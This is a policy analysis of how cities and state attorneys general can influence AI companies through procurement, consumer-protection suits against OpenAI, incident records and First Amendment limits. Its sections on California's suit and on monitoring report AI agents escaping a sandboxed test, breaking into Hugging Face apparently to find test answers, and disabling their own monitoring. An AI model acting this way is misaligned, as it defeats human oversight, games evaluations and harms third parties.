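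In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to allow every lawful military use. The company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million. Unlike the Pentagon, cities usually want more restrictions, but the dispute shows that a vendor with many other customers can refuse a buyer with far more money than San José.

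Cities could gain bargaining power by buying jointly. If 200 cities of that size insisted on identical terms, their business would be worth $360 million a year, and the vendor would have to negotiate only once. Sharing a contract template is a step toward this, but each city can still drop any clause a vendor dislikes, so vendors have little reason to accept the strict version. A joint contract that individual cities could not weaken would give vendors more reason to accept strict terms, though some cities would be reluctant to give up the right to choose their own.

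The market participant doctrine also limits what a county can require of vendors. A county can require that its food aid chatbot pass a bias test, but demanding the same test for everything the vendor sells would have the same legal weakness as Montana's internet contracts. The legally safe requirement protects residents when they deal with the county, but not when they use the same company's chatbot at home.

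### Could a federal law reach purchasing?

The December 2025 order barred White House officials from proposing to preempt state laws on governments' own purchase and use of AI, and the March framework kept that exception. The congressional texts are less clear on purchasing. The June draft would preempt any state or local "law or regulation" aimed at model development and doesn't mention purchasing. A clause in a single contract is probably neither a law nor a regulation. A city ordinance that requires the clause in every AI contract might be, if the clause requires the vendor to disclose how it trained its model.

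The draft's definitions could create a more surprising problem, because anyone who fine-tunes a model (adjusts it with further training) would count as the developer of a new one. A contractor that fine-tuned a model on a county's food aid rules would be a developer, and a county ordinance on how contractors must fine-tune models would regulate development. Judges might well excuse the ordinance under the market participant doctrine, because the county would be setting terms for work it had ordered, but the county would have to go to court to find out.

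An express exception in the FRONTIER Act protects rules on the procurement or use of AI systems "by State governments." The phrase omits cities and counties, which the same section refers to elsewhere as a "political subdivision of a State," so a vendor could argue that Congress left them out on purpose. The omission may be an oversight, and adding "and local" would fix it.

The act's preemption would affect only a few city contracts, because it covers rules about catastrophic risk, which most city purchases don't involve. A city could still ask whether a chatbot gives correct answers in Spanish or whether a vendor keeps residents' data. It would have a weaker legal position if it required a frontier developer to hand over tests of whether its models help with biological weapons, or to report every theft of a model. The act reserves those subjects for federal rules, and a city with no special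 use for the information would struggle to explain why it needed it as a buyer.

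## AI complaints, incident records and state lawsuits, 2025–2026

A state attorney general can sometimes use consumer protection laws to protect residents who use AI at home, which a county's AI contract doesn't do. The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles used such laws against Uber's safety slogans in 2014, and in 2026 at least ten states used theirs against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The suits rest mainly on general law. Federal drafts to limit state AI rules would mostly leave general law alone, so attorneys general would probably keep this power even if Congress passed one.

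### Letters, investigative demands and lawsuits

Attorneys general often begin with a letter. In August 2025, 44 of them warned leading AI companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. That December, a similar group asked 13 companies to accept outside audits and to notify users who had received harmful answers. Such letters make it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a problem, though they have no legal force. What a company knew can matter in Florida, which can collect up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI.

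A subpoena for documents or testimony is binding, although the company can ask a court to narrow it. Officials used both public requests and subpoenas after OpenAI's software broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI for more transparency, City & State PA (2026) reported. The Alabama Attorney General opened an investigation into whether the company had violated state consumer law, and California served OpenAI with a subpoena.

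If an attorney general sues, the usual claims are these:

- Deception. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that would probably mislead a reasonable customer.
- Unfairness. A practice causes substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.
- Negligence. The company failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result.
- Public nuisance. This is the claim Santa Monica brought over Waymo's depots. A court can order the company to stop and to pay for repairing the damage.

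Deception is usually the easiest claim to prove, because officials can compare a company's advertising with its own records. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patient records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate (how often the software made up seriously wrong statements) of less than one in 100,000. Although Texas had no rule on medical AI, it could object that the figure was probably misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

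Nuisance claims are much less certain. Judges developed nuisance law largely for disputes over the use of land, and they disagree about extending it to products. Oklahoma's supreme court refused to do so in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. But in August 2026, New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in addition to a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The order doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but it gives other states a reason to bring similar claims.

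### Florida's suit

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The ten counts include four for unfair or deceptive practices, two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while the chatbot gave users advice on suicide and murder. The state also objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but don't mention that its answers can be wrong.

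To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the complaint cites a study in which about 45 percent of chatbot answers about the news had problems. The study covered several companies' chatbots, so it is weaker evidence about ChatGPT specifically. OpenAI also warns users on screen that ChatGPT can make mistakes, though this may not excuse an advertisement that omits the warning.

The two sides spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. Florida had filed in Highlands County and made only state-law claims. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that one count depended on the federal law that restricts collecting personal data from children under 13. Florida called this "preposterous." In September, about ten weeks after OpenAI moved it, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

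On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The June complaint had asked the court to end unlawful practices "in the State of Florida." A halt to building models would apply wherever OpenAI works, mostly in California, and a judge might well doubt that Florida's consumer law reaches that far. Keeping Florida's minors off ChatGPT is a more ordinary request because people use the service in the state.

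*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion relied partly on incidents OpenAI itself had disclosed, in which its models got around safety restraints. This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to publish their failures voluntarily, because companies that publish more give prosecutors more to use. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company."

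Florida hasn't said what total penalty it wants. Its complaint alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

### The October and November suits

On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. The suits came soon after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied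 to adults*).

The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This demand is hard to connect to a claim that OpenAI misled customers in Iowa, and there is no agreed test for alignment that a judge could apply. OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders.

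California's suit concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the models got out and attacked the platform. About 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

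California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This may be true, but it is only a partial defense, because the deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public.

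The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting only the 50 or so incidents that California says OpenAI kept from the public would bring the total to about $250,000. Counting every Californian who read a misleading safety claim could bring it to billions. The request for binding orders on how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more than the money.

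By early December 2026 none of the ten cases had gone to trial.

### What changed at the companies

OpenAI made most of its changes before the suit that might seem to explain them. Its child protections, for example, followed a different suit, which a California couple filed in August 2025 over their 16-year-old son's suicide. About a week later OpenAI announced parental controls, and three days after that Bonta and Delaware's attorney general wrote to it about children's safety. In late September Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by what OpenAI had done since the couple's suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The parents probably deserve more credit for the controls than the officials do.

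OpenAI then released ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards, in August 2026. Florida's suit, filed two months earlier, may have hurried the launch, though OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits. The eight states' suits came in October, so they can't have caused it.

On August 26, more than a month before California sent its subpoena on September 30, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. It also paused training of its most capable models on September 20, eight days before Florida asked a judge to stop it from building new ones, and resumed on October 1. The hack and the embarrassment that followed explain these steps better than any lawsuit, though the coalition's August demand may have added some pressure.

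California's investigation produced a clearer result on the first grade of the yardstick, information gained. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 public. Nobody outside the company could have found the rest. The company and the state may define an incident differently, however. Walker and Lotz cite an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior, most of them not known to have caused real harm. Depending on the definition, the same models could have 27, 80 or 30,000 incidents.

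California had also gone further than a letter in 2025, when it approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring on the condition that OpenAI accept binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a report by Politico. Bonta could demand this because attorneys general oversee charities, and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Like an airport granting Waymo a permit, the state gave its approval in exchange for terms. The committee didn't prevent the July escape, which involved a model that OpenAI was still testing.

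Smaller companies seem easier to influence. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it also faced several lawsuits by families. Attorneys general can reasonably share the credit for this change in company conduct, which is a result at the second grade.

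The clearest local example is San Francisco, whose city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites in August 2024. The sites used AI to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. The city sued under the same unfair competition law that California later used against OpenAI. By summer 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. The sites had few defenders, and anyone could check whether they still worked.

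### Public incident records and California's mandatory reports

Officials who want to know how often AI systems fail can consult several public records, but none is as consistent as Austin's bus footage.

The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI launched in 2020 and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs, accepts reports from anyone. A submission is normally a link to a published article. Editors check that the article describes an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system, and they group articles about the same event. They don't investigate whether the articles are correct.

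The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on news reports rather than submissions. Its software finds articles about AI from around the world and sorts the events they describe into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it could have. This covers far more events than human editors could. But the monthly count rises when news coverage of AI increases, just as Austin's 311 reports rose when robotaxis were in the news.

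State complaint forms are closer to a city's own incident log. In California, the same office takes complaints about mortgages and chatbots. Texas has a more specific form because the law that bars its cities from regulating AI also requires the attorney general to accept AI complaints online. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can require a company to describe the system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations. A Texas city can't demand this information itself, but it can help a resident file a complaint.

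Complaints about chatbots can be unusually good evidence because the user often has a dated transcript. Organized groups may make better use of this evidence than individuals, since transcripts collected from many families could show a pattern rather than one bad answer. California's $4.6 million settlement with a mortgage company in June 2026 drew partly on information from two legal aid nonprofits, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* (2026).

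All of these records miss harms that nobody connects to an AI system, and they lack data on how many people were exposed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people a week. Many of those conversations may have done no harm, and some may have helped, but the public records contain only the few that led to a news story or a lawsuit.

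Senate Bill 53, California's frontier AI law, makes this voluntary reporting a legal requirement. It is ordinary regulation, and the state can penalize companies that don't report.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | State complaint form | SB 53 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone with a published source | Software scanning the news | Consumers | Developers must, the public may |
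| Who checks | Editors, against a definition | Mostly software | State staff, if they investigate | State emergency office |
| Open to the public | Yes | Yes | Rarely in full | Only a yearly summary, from 2027 |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, model theft that leads to an injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

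The Hugging Face break-in may therefore not have met the definition in California's frontier law. The agents injured nobody, and the exposure of five datasets is far from a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the escape involved deception and how much it raised the risk. Many of the 80 incidents that OpenAI described to investigators would probably fall outside the definition too. The law was written for disasters, so the state had to use a subpoena under a consumer law that long predates AI to learn about smaller failures.

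### When pressure becomes coercion

Official pressure to change a chatbot can violate the First Amendment because a chatbot produces mostly words, whereas an official can press Waymo to keep its cars away from a fire station without raising a free speech question.

The Supreme Court limited informal government pressure on speech in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission had no power to ban or fine anyone, but it sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered objectionable. The notices thanked him in advance for cooperating and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the listed publications, and he stopped selling them. The Court held that this was censorship, even though the commission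 had only given advice and the distributor was legally free to ignore it.

The ruling matters to any government that relies on informal pressure, because the commission's lack of formal power didn't protect it. A city that can't regulate AI could still break the law by sending a company a list of answers it dislikes and having the police follow up.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official with much more power. Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, would be unconstitutional. Officials may criticize a group harshly and try to persuade others to avoid it,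 but they may not use their power to punish or suppress its views.

Lower courts usually ask how the official worded the request, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single answer decides the case. Even a plaintiff who wins on these questions may not recover damages, since an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim.

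Two letters from attorneys general show how the limit applies to AI. In the August 2025 letter, attorneys general threatened consequences, and they can sue companies, so the letter looks coercive on three of the four questions. But they were threatening to enforce valid laws against harming children, which officials may do. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked President Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, which Bailey suggested might be consumer deception. A ranking of presidents is political opinion, and a company that changed it to avoid an investigation would be acting much like the Rhode Island distributor.

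Using a formal subpoena doesn't necessarily protect a government from legal challenge. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because it found that the investigation was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on the social network X.

Some cases fall between these examples and are harder to judge. The eight states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, which sounds like a neutral safety complaint when the advice concerns a fatal dose. But an attorney general who opposes abortion could make the same accusation about accurate information on abortion pills. Requiring proof that a particular answer caused a particular injury would help separate these cases, although it would also make it harder to act before someone gets hurt.

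Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech in a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. The widow of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI in her case, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

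Two kinds of claim mostly avoid the First Amendment problem. The amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so a state can challenge a company's statements about its chatbot more easily than the chatbot's messages to users. Breaking into another company's computers isn't protected speech either, so California's suit is the safest of the ten on this point.

### How AI compares with robotaxis and home-sharing

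Officials got the best results against earlier technologies when they could see a failure themselves, tie it to a place, measure how often it happened, and give the evidence to someone with the power to act. Two AI cases show how much harder this has become.

After the Florida State University shooting of April 2025, authorities reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that he had asked about weapons, ammunition and where crowds gathered. In April 2026 Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Separately, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone.

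| | Waymo cars passing school buses | Illegal vacation rentals | ChatGPT and the shooting | Agents disabling monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Yes, on bus cameras | Partly, through neighbors and listings | Only after police read the chats | No |
| Happens in one place | Yes, on a street | Yes, at an address | The shooting did, the service is everywhere | No |
| Exposure measurable | Roughly, since bus schedules are steady | Only with platform data | Only by the company | Only by the company |
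| Authority able to act | Federal vehicle safety regulator | City or state | Attorneys general and courts | State, in extreme cases or by lawsuit |

Local investigators could read the Florida State University gunman's ChatGPT conversations because they were investigating a crime. They will see such records only after something has gone badly wrong, and only for people who did harm, so they will never see the chats of someone whom ChatGPT talked out of violence. Finding chats on a suspect's phone also proves little by itself. If half of young adults use a chatbot every week, about half of young suspects will have a recent history with one, even if chatbots have no effect on crime. OpenAI argues in a private suit that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable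 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

No city could have discovered that OpenAI's agents had disabled their monitoring, whereas Hugging Face could examine its own computers after the July attack. When a failure stays within a developer's own systems, the public learns of it only if the company publishes it, an employee talks or an investigator asks the right question.

A mayor can close a street to robotaxis during a fire, and California's DMV could keep Waymo off freeways while leaving the rest of its service running. Such local limits would not have contained the agents, which were running on OpenAI's systems and attacked another company over the internet. ChatGPT is easier to limit by location because OpenAI can offer different features in different states. But it runs on the same models everywhere, so states have a better argument for controlling the services their residents use than for ordering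 a company to retrain a model.

Failure rates are easier to measure for chatbots than for robotaxis, because officials can send a chatbot a thousand questions but can't send a thousand school buses past a Waymo car. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, collected 1,200 ChatGPT answers to 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and drugs, and judged just over half of them harmful. The method resembles the one that researchers used to count Uber cars in San Francisco with simulated passengers, and a city or school district could repeat it after every update.

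Such a test measures how a chatbot handles the tester's questions. Real teenagers may ask different ones, and only the company knows how often they do. The problem is worse for agents. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 test runs would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might be a small problem, depending on what the agents did. California's complaint gives the number of incidents but not the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate.

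No federal agency has power over chatbots comparable to NHTSA's over cars. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, but it doesn't certify or recall models. In Florida, the chat records reached an official who could sue, Attorney General James Uthmeier. The local investigation therefore contributed to a result at the third grade, action by the authority that holds the power, though Uthmeier's office still has to persuade a court.
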